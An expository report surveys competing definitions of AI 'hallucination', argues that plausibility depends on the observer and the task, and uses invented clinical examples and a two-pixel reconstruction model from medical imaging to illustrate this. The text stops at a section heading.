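# Defining a hallucination when plausibility depends on the observer

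## What do people mean when they say a model hallucinated?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is, roughly, output from a generative model that looks right but is false, such as a wrong date, an invented source, or a lesion in the scan of a patient who has none. Machine translation researchers were among the first to use the word, for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Others extended it to summaries, question answering, image description and medical scans, and its meaning shifted. No definition is generally accepted, and those in use classify some ordinary sentences differently.

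*Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), a blog post by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, gives the example of a program that summarises consultations between doctors and patients and writes "The patient was vomiting" when the patient was not. If a hallucination is any departure from the truth, this sentence is one. It is also one if a hallucination is content that the source does not support, but on that definition it would remain one even if the patient had been vomiting and never mentioned it. Some researchers reserve a special term for errors that come and go when the same program runs twice on the same input, and they would have to run the program again to know whether the term applies here. If a hallucination is an error that looks right, whether the sentence qualifies depends on the reader, because the patient would see at once that it is false, while a doctor who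 opens the summary a week later would have no reason to doubt it.

### Outputs, references and readers

In this report, the output is the text or image a model produces, and the reference is what someone checks it against, such as a transcript, a clinical guideline or a fully sampled scan. An error is any difference between the output and what is true or what the source supports. Some errors can be found without a reference. Reiter gives the example of a summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". One must be false, even if nobody knows which.

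An output is faithful if it agrees with the source supplied to the model, and factual if it agrees with the real world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an output that is factual but not faithful. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

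Liu and colleagues propose that whoever designs an evaluation should declare the reference world (the facts that count as true), the part of that world available to the model, and a conflict policy (a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict). Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This resolves the Holmes case, since the two researchers have chosen different references. It does not help with the vomiting sentence, because the patient and the doctor share one reference world and differ only in how much of it they know.

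The observer is whoever or whatever judges or uses the output, such as a clinician, a patient or a program. The task is the decision or piece of work that the output serves. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) present a questionnaire they built on how reliable people find a model's answers. They point out that the usual taxonomies relate the text to a reference and leave out the reader. A user may notice and discount one unsupported claim but act on another, and these taxonomies give both the same label.

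### Definitions that need no observer

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the widest definition. It assumes a ground-truth function *f* that assigns each input *s* exactly one correct output, *f(s)*. A model *h* hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i* of its training, its output *hᵢ(s)* differs from *f(s)* for at least one input *s*.

This definition is simple enough to permit a proof. Xu and colleagues list every training stage of every model in some collection down the side of a table, and every possible input along the top. They then construct *f* along the diagonal, so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input, and a variant of the construction makes each of them wrong about infinitely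 many. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from a general-purpose language model.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. The proof constructs *f* specifically to contradict the models on the list, so it does not show that a model must be wrong about any particular body of facts, such as the doses in a hospital's drug list. It also shows only that error is inevitable, and gibberish counts as much as a believable falsehood because the definition does not refer to a reader.

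An older family of definitions depends on whether the source supports the model's output. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers working on summarisation around 2020 counted any passage that the input document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Later surveys split such passages into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from it and may or may not be false. For example, if a company is reported to have missed analysts' forecasts in a news article but to have beaten them in the summary, the hallucination is intrinsic. As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, researchers broadened "source" to include general knowledge, and plain factual mistakes were also called hallucinations.

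*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats hallucination as too mixed a category to be useful and separates out one part of it, confabulation. An answer is a confabulation if it is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

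Farquhar and colleagues detect confabulations by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping the answers that entail one another, and computing the entropy over the groups, which is high when the answers are spread across many meanings. This requires running the model repeatedly, but no reader has to judge the answers. In tests on older models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), the measure separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.691.

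"Confabulation" now also has nearly the opposite meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take a question that a model answered wrongly and ask it again, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no variant does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. So when a model gives the wrong target for sotorasib and the right one on the next run, the wrong answer is a confabulation in the sense of the 2024 paper, which Gal also co-wrote, and a semantic illusion in the 2026 sense. The two senses of "confabulation" overlap when the answers vary but are all wrong.

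Kim and colleagues also restrict hallucination to confident errors, and they count any response that does not explicitly express uncertainty as confident. They considered requiring plausibility, in the sense of fluency, but decided against it because current models write fluently by default and nearly every output would qualify. Their criterion is useful because anyone can check it from the text alone, but it depends only on wording, and a confidently worded claim can still seem ridiculous to the reader. Among 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

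### Definitions that need one

A definition of hallucination that includes the word "plausible" needs to specify plausible to whom. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of model errors. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Any of these dates would be plausible to a stranger but not to Kalai.

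Medical imaging has the most explicit definition of this kind. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), known as the DREAM report, covers PET and SPECT scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. Programs now remove noise from these scans, correct them, or generate one kind of scan from another. Xia and colleagues found that definitions in earlier imaging papers differed on whether removed structures count as well as added ones, whether a hallucination must look realistic or can be dreamlike, and whether conventional software can hallucinate at all.

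Xia and colleagues define hallucinations narrowly, as AI-fabricated abnormalities or artifacts that appear "visually realistic and highly plausible yet are ...". They call large implausible errors, such as an extra organ, delusions. They call the loss of a real lesion, or a uniform shift in brightness, an illusion, because the program has misread something rather than made it up. They stress that illusions still matter clinically. One of their own examples of a hallucination does not fit these categories well. It is a corrected SPECT scan with a "false-negative" perfusion finding, which sounds like a missed abnormality and so like an illusion. Their definition also leaves the observer unspecified, but the rest of the report implies that it must be a physician who reads scans, since they warn that without a reference image even experienced readers may be misled.

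Reiter's definition is the most dependent on the reader. He would count a statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. His example, from earlier work by Thomson and colleagues, is a basketball report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Most readers will assume that he played for the Grizzlies. A reader who follows the league closely may not, so the sentence would not be a hallucination for that reader if the rule is strictly applied.

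Some medical definitions also include harm. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) quotes one that covers "incorrect or misleading medical information that could adversely affect clinical decision making". This makes the task part of the definition. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) does the same by defining a hallucination as an error that is plausible to a given user doing a given task.

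There is a good practical case for using "error" as the general term and reserving "hallucination" for an error that looks right to a specified observer. The vomiting sentence is then an error whoever reads it, but a hallucination for the doctor and not for the patient, a difference the wide definitions have no term for.

Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" is the right word. It ordinarily means a perception without an external stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. Mills and Angell therefore call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), writing as psychiatrists in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, worry that it stigmatises people who hallucinate, and prefer "AI misinformation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer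 "confabulation", and Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", meaning talk without concern for truth. Gunkel and Coghlan, cited in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), reply that "bullshit" is just as anthropomorphic, and that "hallucinate" and "confabulation" are more apt metaphors. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) treats the likeness to clinical symptoms as superficial but instructive for both psychiatry and AI research. Farquhar and colleagues accept that metaphors need care, but think the word caught on because it points to something important. The critics are probably right about the psychology, but a new name would not settle which outputs it covers. For example, "fabrication", which 40.46% of researchers chose in a study that Kim and colleagues cite, fits the basketball sentence no better than "hallucination" does.

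### Four hard cases

The families of definition differ most over statements that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong.

| Definition | Observer needed? | True but misleading | Likely inference | Unverifiable addition | Obvious absurdity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from ground truth, as in Xu and colleagues | No | Yes, unless it is the one correct output | Yes, unless it is the one correct output | Yes, unless it is the one correct output | Yes |
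| Content the source does not support | No | No | Yes, if read strictly | Yes | Yes |
| Confabulation, as in Farquhar and colleagues | No | No | Only if wrong and arbitrary | Cannot be settled | Only if arbitrary |
| Realistic but false content, as in Xia and colleagues | Yes | No | Only if false | Yes, if it looks real | No |
| Anything that misleads the reader, as in Reiter | Yes | Yes | Only if false and believed | Cannot be settled | No, if nobody believes it |

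The basketball sentence is not a hallucination by any test that requires a false or unsupported claim. The framework of Liu and colleagues could catch it if whoever breaks the text into claims also writes down the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. But choosing which implications to write down requires deciding what a reader would take from the sentence, so the result still depends on the observer.

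Likely inferences are common in medicine. Moramarco and colleagues, whose study of consultation notes Reiter cites, found generated statements that were probable but not certain. A reader's comment under his post gives an example. If the input mentions type 1 diabetes, the output can correctly describe the patient as insulin-dependent, because that follows from the diagnosis. The same description would be an unsupported addition if the input mentioned type 2 diabetes, which does not imply insulin dependence. The source-based definition doesn't mention an observer, but applying it in a case like this requires some medical training.

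Researchers disagree about whether unverifiable additions are hallucinations. Source-based definitions count them as extrinsic hallucinations. Liu and colleagues label them unknown and do not count them. Their example is an answer that gives the fictional country of Freedonia two million inhabitants, a figure that no document confirms or refutes. In imaging, the preprint of *DREAM* (2025) required content to be false by comparison with a reference scan. The published version adds that, where no true image exists, a structure counts as a hallucination if the measurement does not support it. This is a sensible change, since in clinical use there is usually no second, better scan to compare with, but it moves the definition from factuality towards faithfulness.

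Suppose, finally, that a model writes in a summary that the patient has two hearts. This is a hallucination by the first two definitions in the table, but by the definition in the DREAM report it would be a delusion. Reiter offers his rule as a reason to count misleading statements and does not address falsehoods that mislead nobody. Read as a complete definition, his rule would exclude them. The choice of definition affects reported hallucination rates. If the count includes both misleading and unbelievable errors, a model with a few errors that all mislead readers can have a lower rate than a model with many errors that no one would believe.

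### What annotators are told to do

People who build test sets cannot leave these cases open, because annotators have to decide what to mark. The guidelines for SHEEP, a set of 20,000 answers to questions about images, are unusually specific. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 of the answers from five vision-and-language models (Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL). The other 1,600 derive from answers in which human writers had planted mistakes. The set covers Chinese, English, French and Italian, and three annotators marked each answer.

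Annotators compare the text with the image and mark content that is inaccurate or more specific than the image warrants. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even though the beach may well be in Thailand. Calling a man a "teacher" counts without evidence such as a class in front of him, and calling a restaurant "Mexican" counts if there is no recognisable food or other sign of its cuisine. Well-supported inferences do not count. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, and even "he looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the picture contains a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

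The definition that Mickus and colleagues give annotators doesn't include plausibility, so an invented detail counts as a hallucination even if it is absurd, although their paper opens with the familiar description of hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible. The guidelines also have no rule for statements that are true but misleading. They are stricter on hedged claims than Kim and colleagues, who don't count an answer that admits uncertainty as a hallucination. Annotators leave a phrase such as "it might be" unmarked but still judge the claim that follows, so they would presumably mark "Thailand" in "it might be a beach in Thailand".

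None of this mentions an observer, yet the Paris rule works only for an annotator who recognises the Eiffel Tower. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that what a viewer can infer from an image may depend on the viewer's background. Their agreement figures are consistent with this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.46 for model answers that another model had preselected, and 0.57 for human-written answers. These annotators had trained on practice items, attended a briefing and worked from the same written rules. Agreement was probably higher for the human-written answers partly because their errors were easier to spot, since the writers had been told to plant mistakes that an annotator could discover from the image without looking anything up.

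## What follows if an error must be plausible to count as a hallucination?

Granstedt and colleagues give the most detailed account of what follows from a plausibility requirement. All five work in the medical devices centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but their September 2025 article is a research proposal, not a rule. Xia and colleagues point out that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does not explicitly mention hallucination.

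Granstedt and colleagues narrow Xu and colleagues' definition. They call any departure from the correct output an error, and keep "hallucination" for errors that are plausible to whoever uses the output.

### Plausibility and impact

Granstedt and colleagues place errors on two axes. Plausibility is how readily an observer who lacks the reference accepts the error as correct, and impact is how much the error damages the task. Somewhere along the plausibility axis lies a threshold, τ, and errors above it are hallucinations. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device perform worse at the task, and benign if it has no significant effect. For an error *e*, an observer *o* and a task *t*, the condition can be written as

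plausibility(*e*, *o*, *t*) > τ(*o*, *t*)

Impact is not part of this condition and only determines which kind of hallucination the error is. Granstedt and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between observers and tasks, so it depends on *o* and *t*. They think studies could find the threshold for particular uses, but they propose neither a value for it nor a way to measure plausibility, which they call "frustratingly elusive".

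Errors below the plausibility threshold are ordinary errors. Granstedt and colleagues describe them as obvious and as traceable to device artefacts or to failures that someone specified in advance. For example, a radiologist who sees that a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off. But an error can have a known cause without being obvious. A filter might smooth a small lesion away completely and leave tissue that looks healthy. Granstedt and colleagues do not say which property decides whether such an error is a hallucination. The simplest interpretation is that a known cause matters because it makes observers suspicious. A radiologist who knows that the filter is on has a reason to doubt a very smooth liver, so the error is less plausible to that radiologist than to a colleague who doesn't know.

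Granstedt and colleagues' main illustration consists of three CT images. The first has line artefacts because the scanner could tilt through only a limited range of angles. Any reader can see that the lines are not part of the patient. The second comes from an AI program that restored detail to a scan with a quarter of the normal resolution. It looks like an ordinary scan, but it contains false loops of bowel and plaque-like features. These become evident only beside the third image, a reference that a conventional algorithm produced from complete measurements. The researchers classify the errors in the first two images as impactful, but only those in the second as hallucinations.

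Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe what seems to be the same example more fully in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They belong to the same FDA centre, and their article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy. The patient has one continuous loop of bowel, but the program drew two. The program was an SRGAN, a type of network introduced in 2017, and they trained it on scans of six patients. The example therefore shows that such errors occur, but it is weak evidence of how often current products make them.

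Granstedt and colleagues do not always apply their own test. Their examples of hallucinations include synthetic photographs of the back of the eye with more than one optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each eye has only one, so an eye doctor would notice the mistake immediately. The photographs could count as hallucinations only for an observer without that knowledge, such as a program trained on synthetic images.

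### Fewer errors and worse outcomes

According to Granstedt and colleagues, patient outcomes could worsen when a hospital replaces a conventional device with an AI-enabled one, even if the new device makes fewer impactful errors. Clinicians know how conventional devices fail, and hospitals have safeguards against those failures. When an error looks like normal anatomy, nobody has a reason to use the safeguards.

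The number of errors that readers accept is what matters to the patient. In an invented example, a conventional device makes 20 impactful errors per 1,000 scans and readers accept 5% of them, so one gets through. An AI device makes only 5 per 1,000 scans, but readers accept 60% of them, so three get through. At that acceptance rate, the AI device would have to make no more than about 1.7 impactful errors per 1,000 scans to do as well as the conventional device.

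This is an argument that something could happen, without evidence that it does. Granstedt and colleagues compare the two devices in a mock-up diagram that contains no data. They cite studies in which AI errors worsened people's judgement, and three court cases from 2023 to 2025 as examples of errors that legal professionals missed. From these, they infer that health professionals are likely to be susceptible too.

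The MRI results of Kc and colleagues fit the first half of the argument. Their program, sFRC, compares small patches of a restored image with the same patches in the reference and flags those that match too poorly. They applied it to four children's brain scans, each reconstructed from a third of the usual data. sFRC flagged 60 of 196 patches in the images made with the standard mathematical method, and 43 in those made with a U-Net, a neural network that another group had published in 2021. The U-Net images also looked cleaner, about as good as the true image. Kc and colleagues reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found real anomalies in most of them, such as thickened grey matter and a missing fold. But they didn't test whether radiologists would make worse diagnoses from the cleaner images, which is the second half of the argument.

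### A blood thinner the patient does not take

In this invented example, a program summarises a patient's record and wrongly lists a blood thinner among the current drugs. Three people may read the summary: the patient's own doctor, a locum (a doctor standing in for a few days) and a billing clerk. The measure of plausibility here is the acceptance rate, the share of observers of one kind who let a given error pass. For the false entry, the rate is 0.10 for the patient's own doctor, 0.70 for the locum and 0.95 for the clerk. For simplicity, τ is 0.5 for everyone.

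If a doctor acts on the entry, for instance by postponing an operation, the damage to the task is 10 units. If the clerk acts on it, the bill contains a wrong code, and the damage is 0.1 units.

| Reader | Acceptance rate | Hallucination at τ = 0.5? | Loss if acted on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own doctor | 0.10 | No | 10 | 1 |
| Locum | 0.70 | Yes | 10 | 7 |
| Billing clerk | 0.95 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.095 |

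The expected loss is the acceptance rate multiplied by the loss. This formula is an illustration and does not come from Granstedt and colleagues. It assumes that everyone who accepts the entry also acts on it, and that an error causes no loss once someone catches it. The second assumption understates the loss, because checking takes time and, as Granstedt and colleagues point out, even benign hallucinations can erode clinicians' trust in a system.

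The clerk is the most likely to believe the entry, but the locum's expected loss is more than 70 times the clerk's. The same entry is therefore an impactful hallucination for the locum, a benign one for the clerk (at least until somebody uses the billing record for treatment), and not a hallucination for the patient's own doctor. Granstedt and colleagues give a similar case, without numbers, in which a summary contains a diagnosis the patient never had. They expect everyone to find it plausible except a doctor who knows the patient's history well.

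### The rate belongs to the model and its readers

On this definition, a hallucination rate is meaningful only for a specified observer. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 summaries and finds 50 that each contain one error like the blood thinner error. The hallucination rate is 5% for locums and zero for the patients' own doctors. A buyer told only that the rate is zero would not know what to expect when a locum is on duty.

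The rate can also change while the model stays the same. If the hospital trains its locums to compare drug lists with actual prescriptions, and their acceptance rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the blood thinner no longer counts as a hallucination for them, and their expected loss falls from 7 to 4. This change in the rate is strange if one thinks of hallucination as a property of a model, but reasonable if the aim is to estimate risk to patients, because the training made patients safer.

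Readers can get worse at spotting errors as well as better. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people judge answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that such errors arise jointly from the model's plausibility and the reader's shortcuts. They changed both the tasks and the scoring method from round to round, so the study can't isolate the effect of density. Still, the results cast doubt on whether one acceptance rate can describe a group of readers under all conditions.

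A worse device can have a lower hallucination rate. Granstedt and colleagues imagine a scan of only half of a body part, with an AI program predicting the other half. The result might be so distorted that experts would easily recognise it as wrong. If the program improved until its predictions looked like real anatomy but were still often false, it would make fewer errors but more hallucinations.

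A developer could exploit the definition by testing a product on the most experienced specialists available, who are likely to find fewer of its errors plausible, and then selling it to general practices. Testing the product on the people who will use it would prevent this, but only if the developer has to disclose whom it was tested on. A product sheet that lists only "hallucination rate: 2%" leaves that information out.

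### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Any single value of τ treats similar cases differently, because nothing changes abruptly for the patient at the threshold. With τ at 0.5, if training lowers the locums' acceptance rate from 0.70 to 0.55, their expected loss falls by 1.5 units but the error still counts as a hallucination. If the rate then falls to 0.45, the loss falls by only one more unit, but the error no longer counts as one.

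*Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a study of the explanations that small reasoning models give for their answers, uses a fixed cut-off of this kind. An explanation counts as hallucinated if it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness, which here means whether it represents the model's actual computation. One justification is that, in a sample of 1,000 explanations, a score of 4 marked the top quarter for plausibility and a score of 2 marked the bottom quarter for faithfulness. But quartiles depend on the sample, so if every model became more convincing, a cut-off recalculated as the top quarter would not reflect the change. A better justification is that these cut-offs also agreed best with hallucinations that people had marked by hand, with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The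 threshold still depends, though, on the judgement of whoever did the marking.

It would be better to use losses to decide which errors deserve a check, and to leave them out of the definition of a hallucination. A threshold τ derived from losses would not be arbitrary, but it would make severity part of the test for plausibility, and the two axes were meant to keep severity and plausibility apart. Suppose that a second check of an entry always catches the error but counts as a loss of 2 units. The check is worthwhile when the acceptance rate multiplied by the loss from the error is greater than 2. For the locum, the loss from the error is 10, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. For the clerk, it is 0.1, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20. No acceptance rate can reach 20, so the false blood thinner would not be a hallucination for a clerk, even though 95% of clerks believe it.

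Measures that don't involve a reader need thresholds too. In sFRC, the threshold sets the level of detail down to which a patch must match the reference. For the CT scans, Kc and colleagues, advised by a medical officer, marked plaques, indentations and distortions as hallucinations in five images and used these to calculate a threshold of 0.35. They then relaxed it to 0.33 because sFRC still caught all three kinds. In another test, on a CT reconstruction method published in 2025, sFRC flagged nothing at 0.33. At 0.50, and with smaller patches, it flagged several regions where the medical officer confirmed errors, including bowel anomalies and a blurred bowel wall. The number of hallucinations in a reconstruction therefore depends on these settings, even though the calculation doesn't use any reader's beliefs.

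*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a mathematical work on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, reaches a similar position. Several different images can fit the same measurements, and a feature that is too inaccurate for quantitative analysis may still help with a diagnosis. The boundary between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination therefore depends on what is acceptable in the application. Acceptable is not the same as plausible, since a doctor can accept a flaw that nobody would mistake for a real feature, but someone who knows the application has to judge both.

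Kc and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice of a single threshold by plotting the hallucination rate across the whole useful range of thresholds, much as a receiver operating characteristic curve summarises a diagnostic test across all its cut-offs. They have not yet validated this curve clinically and expect that doing so will take considerable work. The same method can be applied to plausibility by plotting, for each value of τ from 0 to 1, the share of errors whose acceptance rate is above τ. The area under this curve equals the average acceptance rate of all the errors, so multiplying it by the number of errors gives the number that a reader of the kind being considered can be expected to accept.

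The objection therefore applies to any hallucination rate that depends on a single cut-off, but not to publishing the acceptance rates, since each user can then choose a cut-off or use none.

### Obvious errors can do harm

In the invented example, the blood thinner error does not count as a hallucination for the patient's own doctor, but the doctor's expected loss of 1 is more than ten times the clerk's. A hospital trying to eliminate hallucinations would work on the clerk's problem and ignore the doctor's.

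Granstedt and colleagues accept that obvious errors can matter. They classify the CT image with line artefacts as an impactful error, and they write that lower plausibility doesn't necessarily mean lower clinical impact. An obvious error can do harm if the artefact covers the spot the radiologist needs to see, if the reader is in a hurry, or if the output goes straight into another program without anyone looking at it.

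Other definitions include obvious errors. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, from a pilot scheme run by the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) to test how to regulate AI medical devices, includes "nonsensical outputs" in its description of AI hallucinations. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) divides hallucinations in reconstructed images into two types. Type I covers visible artefacts and unstable structures that a viewer can often identify from the image alone. Type II covers details that look reasonable but do not match the true image, so they can only be found by comparing the two images. Both types must look like meaningful content, which excludes ordinary blur and random noise.

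This division has a practical advantage, since a developer who reports both types can't leave out the visible errors by redefining them. But it separates the types by whether the error can be seen in the image, which depends on who is looking. A false loop of bowel that is Type II for a general practitioner may be Type I for an abdominal radiologist, so the division would still need a named observer to be applied consistently.

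The objection is right that anyone who treats a hallucination rate as a measure of safety will miss real dangers, but this is not a good reason to reject the definition. Granstedt and colleagues never claim that errors below the plausibility threshold are harmless. They separate the two groups because different safeguards work against them. Training readers to recognise artefacts helps with line artefacts, but not with a false loop of bowel that looks exactly like a real one. Detecting that requires a reference scan or a second source of information. An evaluation should therefore report all impactful errors first, and then how many of them the intended readers would accept.

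### Is it easier to count errors without an observer?

An evaluation that depends on readers is expensive and its results vary. Suppose that 14 of 20 locums accept the blood thinner, a rate of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so the study has not established that the rate is above a threshold of 0.5. A second team with another 20 locums could easily reach the opposite verdict on the same sentence. By contrast, anyone who runs sFRC with the same settings on the same images should get the same number, and Kc and colleagues have published their code and data.

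Kim and colleagues avoid relying on an observer by judging an answer only by its wording, on the ground that nearly all model output is fluent. That is a good argument against defining plausibility as fluency, but it does not apply to defining plausibility by acceptance rates. Those rates can vary widely for the same fluent sentence, as they do among the three readers of the blood-thinner entry.

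Even without an observer, the result depends on how the test is set up. Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Gemma 3 12B from 2025, on factual questions, and used reworded prompts to sort the wrong answers. When every prompt just asked for an answer, 98% of the wrongly answered questions counted as hallucinations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added one prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share counted as hallucinations fell to 68%. A second laboratory could reproduce either figure if it knew which prompts to use. It could also reproduce an acceptance rate if it knew which readers to recruit, although readers are harder to standardise than prompts.

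A reproducible metric can also measure the wrong thing. Kc and colleagues applied sFRC to bicubic interpolation, an old, simple way of enlarging images that blurs them but invents no organs or lesions. On one set of CT images, sFRC flagged 36.8% of the patches, compared with 3.7% for the SRGAN that had drawn the false bowel loop. Read as hallucination rates, these figures would mean that interpolation hallucinates about ten times as often as the neural network. Kc and colleagues built sFRC for AI and other non-linear methods, and they recommend simpler measures for the visible errors that conventional methods make. But sFRC can't distinguish visible errors from plausible ones, because it measures how far a patch departs from the reference, not whether anyone would notice the error.

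Counting hallucinations in text often requires human judges, even when plausibility is not a criterion. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries by now-outdated language models, includes a category of "questionable" cases, whose classification may depend on whom one asks. It also has a "benign" category for additions that are not in the source but are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader finds them acceptable or even welcome. Granstedt and colleagues instead use "benign" for a plausible error that does not affect the task. The false blood thinner is benign for the billing clerk in their sense, but it would be "unwanted" in *FaithBench* because nothing supports it.

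Medical researchers already accept measurements that depend on readers, and routinely test imaging devices by having several readers interpret the same cases. As Kc and colleagues point out, such a study covers only the task the readers perform, while hallucinations are variable and hard to predict. A study of liver lesions may therefore miss a false loop of bowel. This serious limitation is the best argument for starting with a count that needs no reader. A program can search thousands of images for differences from the reference, while a panel of radiologists can look at perhaps a few hundred.

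The objection is therefore right about method. Errors are easier to count than hallucinations, and calculating acceptance rates requires a list of errors to show readers. But the count alone doesn't show how many of those errors a hospital's own staff would believe, and the false bowel loop is dangerous because they would probably believe it.

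## Why can a false structure in an image ruin one task and leave another unaffected?

A false structure damages a task only if it changes something the task depends on. The extra loop of bowel in the CT example could mislead a surgeon planning an operation on the gut but would make no difference to a doctor checking the same scan for a broken hip. Granstedt and colleagues write that a distortion in an irrelevant part of an image seldom affects a patient's care, while the same distortion elsewhere can lead to a misdiagnosis. An overall error score can be the same in both cases. The reason lies in how scanners produce images, particularly in what they do not measure.

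### What the measurements leave out

A CT or MRI scanner does not record a picture. It records a list of numbers, each of which depends on many points in the body at once, and a program works backwards from these numbers to an image. The standard model is

g = Hθ + n

where θ is the object, written as a list of pixel values, g is the list of measurements, n is noise, and H is a matrix that describes how the scanner turns pixels into measurements. Reconstruction means estimating θ from g. In MRI, each measurement captures one pattern of light and dark stripes across the whole slice. Collecting fewer of them shortens the scan, which is why so much research goes into reconstructing images from incomplete data.

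When there are fewer measurements than pixels, some changes to the object do not affect any measurement. Such a change ν satisfies Hν = 0, and the set of all such changes is the null space of H. Since H(θ + ν) = Hθ, two patients who differ only by ν would produce the same data apart from noise.

The reconstruction program has to fill in this part of the image from prior knowledge, meaning assumptions about what such images usually look like. In older methods, people write these assumptions down, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Neural networks learn theirs from training images. Either kind of assumption can hold for most patients but be wrong for the one being scanned, especially if that patient has an abnormality missing from the training set. Granstedt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge can make an image easier for people to use, but cannot add information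 about the patient that the scanner did not collect.

### Two pixels and one sum

The smallest useful example has two pixels. Suppose the scanner measures only their sum, without noise, and the true object is (3, 1), so the measurement is 4. The null space consists of all pairs of the form (*a*, −*a*), because adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Any pair that adds to 4 fits the data perfectly.

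One method returns (1, 3) and another returns (5, −1). Both are wrong by 2 in each pixel, so both have a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. A third method splits the sum evenly and returns (2, 2), with a squared error of 2.

| Image | Squared error | Total | Brighter side | Brightest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: (3, 1) | 0 | 4 | Left | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 8 | 4 | Right | 3 |
| (5, −1) | 8 | 4 | Left | 5 |
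| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | Neither | 2 |

Suppose the two pixels are the halves of a thyroid gland, and their values show how much radioactive tracer each half has absorbed. A doctor who needs the total uptake gets the right answer from all three images. A surgeon who intends to remove the more active half would operate on the wrong side with (1, 3) and on the correct side with (5, −1). Someone who needs only the highest uptake in either half gets the right answer only from (1, 3). The image with the smallest squared error fails for the last two tasks.

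Uptake cannot be negative, so anyone who knows what the numbers mean would immediately reject (5, −1), which makes it an ordinary error for that observer. The surgeon would probably refuse to use the image at all, so having the bright spot on the correct side would not help. But (1, 3) looks like a normal scan of a gland with an active right half. It is an impactful hallucination for the surgeon and a benign one for the doctor who needs the total.

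A good prior doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the left half is more active in 90% of patients, and a developer trains a network on their scans. Given a total of 4, the network makes the fewest mistakes about the side by always returning something like (3, 1). It is then right for nine patients in ten, and for the tenth it produces an equally convincing image that shows the wrong half as more active. In all ten cases, its information about the side comes from other patients.

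### Maps of what the prior got wrong

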